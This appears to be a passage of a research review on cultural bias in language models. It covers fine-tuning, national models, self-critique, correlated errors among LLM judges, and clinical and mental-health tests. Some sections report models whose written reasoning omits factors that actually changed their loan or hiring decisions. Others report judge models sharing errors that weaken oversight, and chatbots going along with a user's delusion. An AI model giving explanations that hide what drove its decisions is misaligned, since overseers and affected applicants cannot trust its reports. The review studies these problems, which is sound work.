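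*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests this method on a single survey question, how important God is in one's life, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered it as 63 kinds of people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The researchers measured how far each model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible. They then trained each model on the five groups it matched worst, using those groups' most common answers to other questions, none about religion.

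The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, fit worst were all American. Training on 1,180 examples, which took less than 14 minutes, reduced its misfit for them by an average of 16.8% on a question it had not trained on. But its misfit for Chinese groups rose by 50.2%, and its five worst groups were now all older Chinese people. Misfit for Slovaks, whose religious views are more like Americans', happened to fall by 10.4%. The most likely explanation is that Bielik had learned to give higher numbers for nearly everyone. Across the 58 groups outside the training set, the average change was not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the increase for Chinese groups.

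Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Chinese answers increased its misfit instead of reducing it, by 13.9% for the five target groups and 27.6% for the other Chinese groups. With so few target groups, the first increase could be chance. Qwen may have been too small to learn from the examples, or its earlier post-training may have been too strong, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also covered only one question and three countries, which is a narrow basis for judging fine-tuning in general.

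Developers could make a separate adapter for each country and use it only for people from there, so that a correction meant for Americans wouldn't affect Chinese users. But the company would have to know or guess where each user comes from. And if developers train each adapter on a group's most common answers, as in this experiment, it will learn nothing from people who disagree with their group, such as the daughter in Jaipur.

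Another weakness of survey training is that people's general values are a poor guide to their views in particular cases. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values the person would put first in a concrete situation, and were right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence on questions about law and justice, but gave it much less weight on questions about their own lives. A model that learned from a survey that Indians respect authority could still be wrong about what the same people think of a daughter's marriage.

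Collecting ratings of whole answers might not solve this. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Ratings from Jaipur might therefore teach a model mostly to be more helpful. Yao and colleagues propose asking people directly which values should guide an answer, and in what order.

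### Models built for one country or region

Many governments now support "sovereign" models, which companies build for a particular country or language. A developer can pretrain such a model from scratch and control everything it learns. Continuing to train an existing model on local text is much cheaper, but the model keeps most of what it learned in its original training.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six general ones. When the prompt named no country, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models were. On 94 opinion questions where Indians and Americans differ, no Indian model leaned significantly toward Indian opinion, and three leaned significantly toward American opinion. For example, 53% of Indian respondents said that military rule would be a somewhat or very good way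 to govern, but the Indian model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That is a failure if the model should match local opinion, though someone who cares more about political rights may prefer its answer.

Indian training didn't reliably add knowledge of India either. Agarwal and colleagues could compare four of the Indian models with the general models they came from. On factual questions about Indian culture, three were less accurate than the original models and one was slightly more accurate. On etiquette questions that named only the country, Sarvam-M was right 35% of the time, compared with 61% for the Mistral model it came from. For example, it accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful, while the Mistral model correctly rejected it. Some of this loss may have arisen because the researchers used versions of the general models that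 could already follow instructions, while Indian developers often started from versions that could not.

The problem also appeared in an experiment with 115 Indian participants, some of whom wrote short essays with suggestions from Sarvam-M. For favorite foods and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian, and it proposed a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the prompt said the user was Indian, all the first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

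Agarwal and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of text that Indians wrote themselves. Several of the developers had used machine translations of English instructions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an experiment that supports this explanation. A model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. The Indian models were also small, and larger ones may do better.

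Models that are better at a language don't reliably fit its culture better. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared three families of models with survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models fitted local opinion better as their language skills improved, but the OpenAI and OLMo models showed no consistent pattern. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that some homegrown models are much less accurate than foreign ones on questions about their own society.

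Other evidence suggests that a model's origin does matter. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that produced them, whatever the language of the prompt. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar finding by Karinshak and colleagues, who used open-ended answers. This may be partly because large Chinese companies pretrain their own models on a great deal of Chinese text, while most of the Indian developers adapted Western models. But that doesn't explain why Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained itself, leaned American, or why Qwen3-4B matched Chinese views on religion less closely than Slovak or American ones. A buyer who wants a model with local values has to test for them, since neither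 its language nor its country of origin is a reliable guide.

Developers also have to decide how large a region to treat as one culture. Several companies market their models using the idea of a single Arab culture, which *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticizes for neglecting differences within the Arab world. The developer of an Indian model has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a father and daughter in Jaipur may disagree about what their community values.

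## Whether models can find and correct their own assumptions

Testing a model's values takes time and local knowledge, so it would be convenient if a model could test itself. A developer could have a chatbot draft a reply to the father in Jaipur, check the draft for assumptions that don't suit his family, and revise it before he sees it. In self-critique, a model reviews its own output for faults without outside information.

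Whether models can find and correct their own assumptions depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse: stating a criticism when asked, noticing a fault that nobody has pointed out, and reporting what led to a decision. Having one of these abilities is weak evidence of having the others. For example, the chatbots that Barkin tested could define *malu* as partly social but treated it as a private emotion when a scenario called for the idea.

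### The argument that self-critique is not independent

There is a simple argument that models can't criticize their own assumptions:

1. Criticizing an assumption requires a standard that is independent of it.
2. A model's standards come from the same training as its answers.
3. A model's critique of its answers is therefore not independent of the assumptions behind them.

If training has given a model a tendency to put personal preferences first, the model will probably write advice that does so and then approve that advice for the same reason. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares people inside a culture to fish that can't perceive water, because the values in their everyday language are too familiar to notice. Models learn the same values from text those people write.

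Culture shapes people too, yet they criticize their own societies, so a critic doesn't need a standard wholly free of their upbringing. But people often get their standard from a new experience, such as marrying into another family, living abroad for a few years or seeing advice turn out badly. A model that reviews its own draft has no new experience between the draft and the review.

Training text contains many traditions and their criticisms of one another, which gives a model plenty of material for questioning its own assumptions. For example, it may have processed Confucian attacks on individualism and feminist attacks on Confucian families. But the model may not use this material when it is relevant. Veselovsky and colleagues found that models often don't use what they know about a culture until a prompt mentions it.

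A prompt can also supply an outside standard, for example by telling the model to check its advice against what an Indian grandparent thinks children owe their family. The model might do this well, but someone has to suspect a bias before writing such a prompt, and the users who most need the check are the ones who don't.

These objections show that independence is a matter of degree. The argument is a reason to expect self-critique to miss some of what the original answer missed, but only experiments can measure how much.

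### Using a second model as the critic

A developer could use another company's model as the critic to try to make the review more independent. LLM judges, language models that grade language model outputs, already do much of this work because they are cheaper and faster than people. A judge may favor its own responses, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. The size of this bias varies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no such bias on most measures for GPT, Claude and Mistral models, while Llama 3 8B graded its own answers unusually harshly on faithfulness to their sources.

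Shared mistakes are harder to avoid than favoritism. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each model accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent (r = 0), both models would accept the same 9% of false claims. With r = 0.36, this overlap would be about 16.6%. Reducing r to 0.26 would lower it only to about 14.5%, because much of the overlap comes from each model being wrong so often.

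Those two correlations are real averages from the study, the first for pairs of models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on factual claims and read the models' judgments from their internal activity in two ways. With one method, choosing a partner from another family reduced the rate at which both models accepted false claims from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the errors were less correlated.

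Adding more judges may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite research by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge from different companies tended to make the same errors.

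These studies mostly used questions with accepted answers, so they don't measure shared cultural assumptions directly. But a model developed in another country may not be a very independent critic, because all 17 models in Rahman and Salam's test chose the answers written for Nordic Europe most often, regardless of where their developers were based.

### Finding cultural errors that nobody has pointed out

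*JuICE*, by Google and universities in South Korea and Indonesia, is the most detailed test of whether models notice cultural faults. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of how-to advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The responses were in English and, for the last three countries, also in the main local language. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country.

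Two native speakers independently read each response and marked any passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also marked passages in these responses. Native speakers then checked the marks, and the researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about 40% of them thick.

The researchers then had ten models look for the errors. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that match an error on the list, and recall is the share of listed errors that the judge finds. A judge could get high recall by marking nearly everything, or high precision by marking only the most obvious mistakes. The F1 score therefore combines the two and is low if either is low:

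F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the listed errors (recall), and 46% of its marks matched a listed error (precision). Some of its other marks may have been right, since the list leaves out errors on which the native speakers disagreed. Claude Opus 4.7 marked passages more selectively, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.36.

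The table shows the range of recall among the six judges with the highest F1 scores.

| Kind of error | Thin or thick | Listed errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Thin | 36–72% |
| False statement about a culture | Thin | 38–69% |
| Custom applied too broadly or too narrowly | Thick | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 25–55% |
| Essential context missing | Thick | 19–31% |

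Looking things up doesn't solve the problem. One model described *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, as if it were specifically about mourning the dead. An automated fact-checker used a Google search to confirm that han is a Korean concept of grief, but Korean readers still flagged the passage because han is a much broader historical feeling. The search-based checker had an F1 score of only 0.12, and a version that used Wikipedia scored 0.20.

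Native speakers in the study marked an average of about 2.3 cultural errors per response, while GPT-5.1 marked about 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro about 4.9. Many of the models' marks survived the readers' check, so the models had found real errors that local readers had overlooked, though the readers could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. Thick errors made up a larger share of what people found (46.5%) than of what Gemini (39.1%) or GPT (24.0%) found.

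People and models therefore notice partly different things. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, the best recall was 0.48 and no model's F1 was above 0.26. Unlike recall, the F1 figure probably understates the judges' performance, because a correct mark on an error that only models had found would count as a false alarm.

Judges did better when they had a list of error types. Definitions and examples of each type raised Gemma 4 31B's recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 score hardly changed. For two Gemini models, the extra guidance raised recall of thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points, but their F1 scores fell slightly. When the researchers gave Gemma examples of thin errors only, it found fewer errors of most thick types. These results support the idea that a prompt can supply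 an outside standard, though this standard came from Qadri and colleagues' work with people in South Asia, not from the models.

Four models built for Korea or Southeast Asia were worse judges than the strongest general models, even on responses in the languages they were built for. Average F1 scores were lowest for American responses in English (0.21) and highest for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali (0.42). The Bengali responses had many simple mistakes in language, which are easier to find, so the higher score doesn't show better knowledge of Bangladesh.

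The task in *JuICE* is in some ways easier than self-critique, because the prompts told the judges to look for errors and most of the judges were newer than the models that had written the text. The native speakers came largely from universities, so the list may omit things that an older or less educated reader would find odd.

### When two groups of readers disagree

*JuICE* kept only errors that local readers agreed about, but a judge may also have to rate things that people from different countries see differently. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality but which can suggest a fresh and reliable meal in China. The paper tested this kind of rating with 626 computer-generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese. Five Americans and five people from mainland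 China, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5.

Raters from the same country largely agreed, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. This difference was not due to either group failing to recognize what the images showed. Six models, three American and three Chinese, then rated the same images. For images of China, the models' ratings differed from the American raters' by an average of 1.83 points and from the Chinese raters' by 0.94. For images of America, the models' ratings were slightly closer to the American raters'.

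Much of the models' apparent preference for the Chinese view comes from how rarely they give low ratings, a response bias like those Meyer and colleagues found in personality tests. Only 6% to 16% of each model's ratings were 1 or 2, and the Chinese raters often rated the disputed images higher than the American raters did. With a different set of images, the same bias could make a model appear to prefer the American view.

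Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural tilt remains even after allowing for this. When they told the models to rate as an American would, five of the six still leaned toward the Chinese view on images of China. But on the images that Americans rated lowest, even the strongest American prompt produced low ratings only 22% to 27% of the time. The same reluctance could therefore explain part of the remaining tilt. Showing the models five sample ratings, one for each point on the scale, made the tilt slightly larger.

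A developer would have found these judges fairly accurate when checked against Chinese raters alone, but poor when checked against American raters.

### Telling a model to correct itself

Moral self-correction means following a model's answer with a general instruction to make the answer more ethical. A typical instruction is "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." It doesn't specify what, if anything, is wrong. Researchers often test this method with a set of questions called BBQ. In one, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the question is which of them lacks empathy. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

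Instructing a model to correct its own answers often improves them in tests. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave a small model called Zephyr the same instruction over several rounds. Its answers improved and then stopped changing, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and after several for longer text. Researchers disagree about whether such instructions change what happens inside a model or only its wording.

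There is good evidence that correction prompts change a model internally. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which differ between, for example, polite and abusive text. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how correction prompts shifted the hidden states of six small models. The shifts pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference between toxic and harmless text. They then added the shifts directly to the hidden states, without the prompt, and the models' behavior still changed. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the prompt did.

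However, a model may correct a stereotyped answer without identifying what was wrong with it. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where a model had corrected a stereotyped answer, and asked it whether a text contained a stereotype about a particular group. It was right in only 63% to 67% of these cases, and guessing on a yes-or-no question would often be right too. When they trained small models on examples of correction, leaving out the sentence that named the stereotype usually improved the models' corrections, which suggests that the models were relying on a shortcut.

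Both findings can be true, because an instruction can push a model's internal state toward what the model has learned to treat as acceptable, even if it doesn't identify the fault. Lee, Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse instruction. On a scale where 1 means an action clearly respects social norms, telling Qwen2.5-7B to be more moral raised its score from 0.87 to 0.99, while telling it to violate the norms lowered its score from 0.88 to 0.09.

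That is useful for insults and stereotypes, because most people agree on what counts as an improvement, but it is less useful for the father in Jaipur. Making the advice more ethical could mean giving more weight to his daughter's choice or to her duties, and the model would probably follow whichever meaning was more familiar from its training.

Telling a model to ignore information can also make its decisions worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and sex. For GPT-4.1, including race and sex shifted the logarithm of the odds of a "yes" by an average of 3.85. Telling the model to ignore them increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided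 without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions somewhat reduced the models' preferences for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the models gave without that information.

Christian and Mazor then let each model send a question, with race and sex removed, to a fresh copy of itself. The model could compare its answer with the copy's actual answer instead of a guess, and it usually deferred to the copy. The method works because the biasing fact is in the question, where someone can delete it. It can't remove a model's default values. The father's question doesn't contain the ranking of autonomy above family harmony, so there is nothing to delete, and a fresh copy would have the same ranking. In Rao and colleagues' study, removing names also didn't close the gap between Indian and British interview scores.

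### Whether a model reports what drove its decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might look there for assumptions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed an automated way to check whether this reasoning leaves any out. The method, a form of matched-pair test, changes only a cultural or demographic detail of a case and compares the two outputs. They applied it to seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job, approving loans and admitting students to university.

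1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests details that might affect the decision, such as religion.
2. For each detail, a language model rewrites applications in two versions, one that emphasizes the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. The researchers examine the pairs in which the decision changed. They count the detail as a bias if significantly more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. They count the bias as unreported if the reasoning cites the detail in no more than 30% of these pairs.

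One pair of loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision changed, its explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

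Most of the unreported biases concerned sex or race. They were small, generally 2 to 6 percentage points, and favored women and minority applicants. Others were closer to cultural bias. Two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more likely to approve loans for applicants with better English, and the Gemma models also favored a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues note that an unreported influence isn't necessarily unfair, but a rejected applicant who read the model's explanation would not learn that tone had affected the decision.

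Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such details far more often, citing one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a detail doesn't prevent it from affecting the decision. The method also counts a bias as reported when a model mentions the detail only to call it irrelevant, so it could miss a bias that the model denies.

To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma secret instructions to favor certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these hidden biases. Its main weakness is another case of the independence problem, because a language model suggests what to test. If the model doesn't suggest a British way of answering interview questions, for example, the method won't test for it unless a person adds it.

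In an earlier study, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. They ran five small models on BBQ and had a larger model label each piece of reasoning as biased or not. For most of the 11 kinds of bias, biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was always below 0.6. They conclude that a model can give a biased answer without biased reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they counted every wrong answer as biased, including mistakes unrelated to stereotypes, which would lower the correlation.

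Their other results suggest that reasoning can influence answers. Giving a model unbiased reasoning it had written earlier made its answers fairer, and giving it biased reasoning made them less fair. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others.

### When reasoning reduces bias

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) found much larger benefits. They adapted a psychological test in which a model pairs words with one of two groups, such as "career" words with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health.

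| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning substantially reduced bias in Claude. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had much less bias than GPT-4.1, but reasoning may not explain the whole difference because the two are different models. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

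A second experiment helps explain the result. It looked at neutral words that have good or bad associations because of the words that usually appear near them. "Cause", for example, often appears with damage or illness, and "restore" with peace or health. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers emphasized in training. Developers train models to avoid stereotypes about women and careers, but have no reason to train them to avoid associations with the word "cause".

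If that is right, reasoning should help most with biases that developers already know about. The assumption that a son should set boundaries with his relatives may be more like the second kind of association, because a developer who shares it has no reason to train against it. Nobody has tested this directly. Apsel and Jones also warn that a model could score better on this test and still show the same bias elsewhere.

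### Which version of the claim holds

Models can criticize some of their own assumptions. They find many errors that native speakers agree are real, including some thick ones, and they find more when told what kinds to look for. But the evidence suggests that a model's self-critique is not reliable enough to be the only check, especially on values and connotations that nobody has told it to examine. A model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to those values and connotations either.

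The narrower claim rests partly on indirect evidence. The work on self-correction studied stereotypes in small models, and *JuICE* tested whether models could find errors in stories and everyday advice. A more direct test would compare a leading model's criticisms of its own advice on family disputes with criticisms from readers in the society concerned. Better results on this test would weaken the case for outside review of such advice.

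For now, a developer can reasonably use a model for a first review, since it will catch problems that a tired or inexperienced person would miss. But if the model flags nothing in the reply to the father in Jaipur, that is only weak evidence that a family there would have no objections.

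## Cases from health care, social care, hiring, asylum and content moderation

The harm from a model failing to detect some of its own assumptions depends on how people use its output. Researchers have tested models on tasks in medicine, social care, hiring, asylum and content moderation, where a biased output could affect someone's treatment, income or safety. Many tests check for unequal treatment, because researchers can change a patient's race or sex by editing a few words. Fewer check for cultural bias, and almost none examine how the output affects real decisions.

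### Medical advice when only the patient's identity changes

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran the largest of these tests. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. All nine models showed these patterns.

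The income result involves a value judgment about who should get an expensive scan. A patient's income doesn't change what a scan would reveal, but in some countries it affects who gets one, and models may have learned that pattern and repeated it as medical advice. Other differences are easier to defend. A doctor might see a homeless patient sooner because that patient will find it hard to rest or return for a second visit. As with the hijab and the baseball cap, identical treatment isn't always fair, so a test like this can detect a difference without showing whether it is wrong.

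In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 in the same way on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tendency. Ten models assessed 100 invented stomach and bowel cases, each in 34 versions. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients with no stated background, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for patients with low incomes. If models recommended the assessment for 20% of patients with no stated background, an odds ratio of 1.63 would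 mean they recommended it for about 29% of Black homeless patients.

The models may have treated poverty as a sign that stomach pain is psychological, or as a source of distress that deserves attention in its own right. The recommendation is the same either way, but the first assumption could delay treatment for a bowel disease.

The problem extends beyond Western models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that their outputs varied with a patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. For example, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. All of these results concern unequal treatment and come from tests.

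### Tests that found little or no difference

Null results are uncommon in this field. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that 93.7% of studies that looked for gender bias reported it. Journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no bias, so this figure probably overstates how often models are biased.

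One exception concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent evaluation of the service's safety. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered 960 responses and found no significant effect of race, gender or access to care on how urgently the service told people to seek help. But TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) notes that the results don't rule out medically important differences.

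Although the service treated patients equally, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies. When a case description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift toward less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. If people in some societies tend to understate pain, the service could underrate their emergencies even while ignoring their race. Changing a label could not reveal such a cultural bias, nor the possible preference for a British style in job interviews.

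Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. They attached the same invented patient history to every image and varied only race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, but the average shifts were less than 6% of one step on scales such as a five-step scale of how invasive the treatment should be. The models' diagnoses agreed with one another hardly more often than expected by chance. A dental patient would therefore have more reason to worry about which model the clinic uses than about the race recorded on the form. The researchers did not check the diagnoses for accuracy, so they could not determine whether any group received worse advice.

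*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* measured accuracy using 286 cases with known diagnoses. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed each case for eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

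Black patients were the group affected in four of the ten cases where accuracy was lower for a racial group. An even split among the four groups would be two or three each, so this is weak evidence that Black patients were at a particular disadvantage. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning fits the finding that reasoning reduces familiar social biases in some models, though a difference can lose statistical significance without disappearing.

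### Whose medicine a model follows

Medical societies in different countries publish guidelines on which scan to order, and these sometimes differ. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline conflicted with one from elsewhere, such as France, Britain or Canada. They asked three models which scan to order, without naming a guideline. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French reduced this to between 24 and 26.

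The guidelines contain value judgments about radiation, cost and speed. For a suspected stroke, American practice favors a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French practice favors an early MRI scan, which helps doctors find the cause. Either can be reasonable, but a French hospital organizes its staff and equipment around French practice, and French courts judge doctors by it. A model that recommends the CT scan there shows the same kind of cultural bias as one that names George Washington when someone asks in Portuguese about the first president.

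Because the guidelines are written down, the researchers could measure how well different remedies worked. The table shows how often each model followed a non-American guideline correctly.

| Model | Prompt names the guideline | Prompt names it, with web search | Prompt includes its full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

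When the prompt named an American guideline, the models followed it correctly in 77% to 87% of cases. Supplying the full text nearly closed this gap. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by reporting accuracy above 90% for every model, when Mistral scored 86.7% across all guidelines. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers chose cases in which guidelines conflict, so the results don't show how often a French doctor would encounter the problem.

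*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer a patient's own expectations from earlier conversations. It used 60 invented users from six cultures, including Afghan, Maori and Nepali, and gave each a random mix of traditional values, so two Nepali users might differ on whether to defer to elders about medical decisions. Each user had 18 past conversations with an assistant, which revealed these preferences without naming a nationality. Five models then answered 52 questions from real health forums for each user.

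GPT-5.2's advice accommodated 6.5% of the norms that users wanted to follow and 51.7% of those they wanted to avoid. The second figure is weak evidence that the model used past conversations to identify preferences, because it scored 47.3% without seeing any. For example, advice that never mentions elders suits a user who doesn't want to consult them, even if the model hasn't detected that preference. Listing each user's preferences in the prompt raised the 6.5% figure to only 22.2%.

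The scores are rough. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and scoring checklists and graded the answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. A good answer about a rash may also not need to mention the family. And the benchmark counts accommodating a norm as correct, which is a value judgment. One of the Afghan norms is hesitating to ask questions, and a caring answer might respect that hesitation or encourage the user to overcome it.

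### Support for people in distress

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of models as therapists. In the first, models were given descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, then asked questions from an American survey of stigma, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B gave them 75% of the time, but no model gave them about people with ordinary troubles. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

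A language model has no family, so these answers show which attitude it reproduces rather than what it would do. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behavior. Within these limits, the answers show unequal treatment by diagnosis and an ethical bias toward caution over including people who are ill.

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote ten messages that suggested serious symptoms, such as delusions or suicidal thoughts, and judged the replies against clinical guidelines. In one message, the user claims to be dead and asks why everyone is behaving normally. None of the language models' replies contradicted this. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately to fewer than 80% of messages overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists and about 50% for five commercial therapy chatbots.

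These chatbots were available to the public, but the messages were scripted, so the experiment shows a danger but doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The researchers chose situations where they thought the right reply would be much the same everywhere, so the failures are not evidence of cultural bias. Moore and colleagues think models' tendency to agree with users is a likely cause. The models are also old now.

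Two studies from 2026 tested whether the language of a message changes how serious a model rates the problem it describes. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who has no energy and finds it hard to concentrate. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist.

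| Model and question | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

The prompts also told the models to answer as people who grew up in China or the United States would, so the experiment measured how the models imitate people rather than what they would advise by default. Naming the United States instead of China as the setting lowered ChatGPT's depression rating but raised DeepSeek's. The study used only one message and two models, so it can't show how general the effect of language is.

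In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts into four levels of depression, using the English originals and Chinese translations. Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, but the errors differed. GPT-4o underestimated severity for 43 posts only in Chinese and for 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The downward shift was largest for moderate and severe cases.

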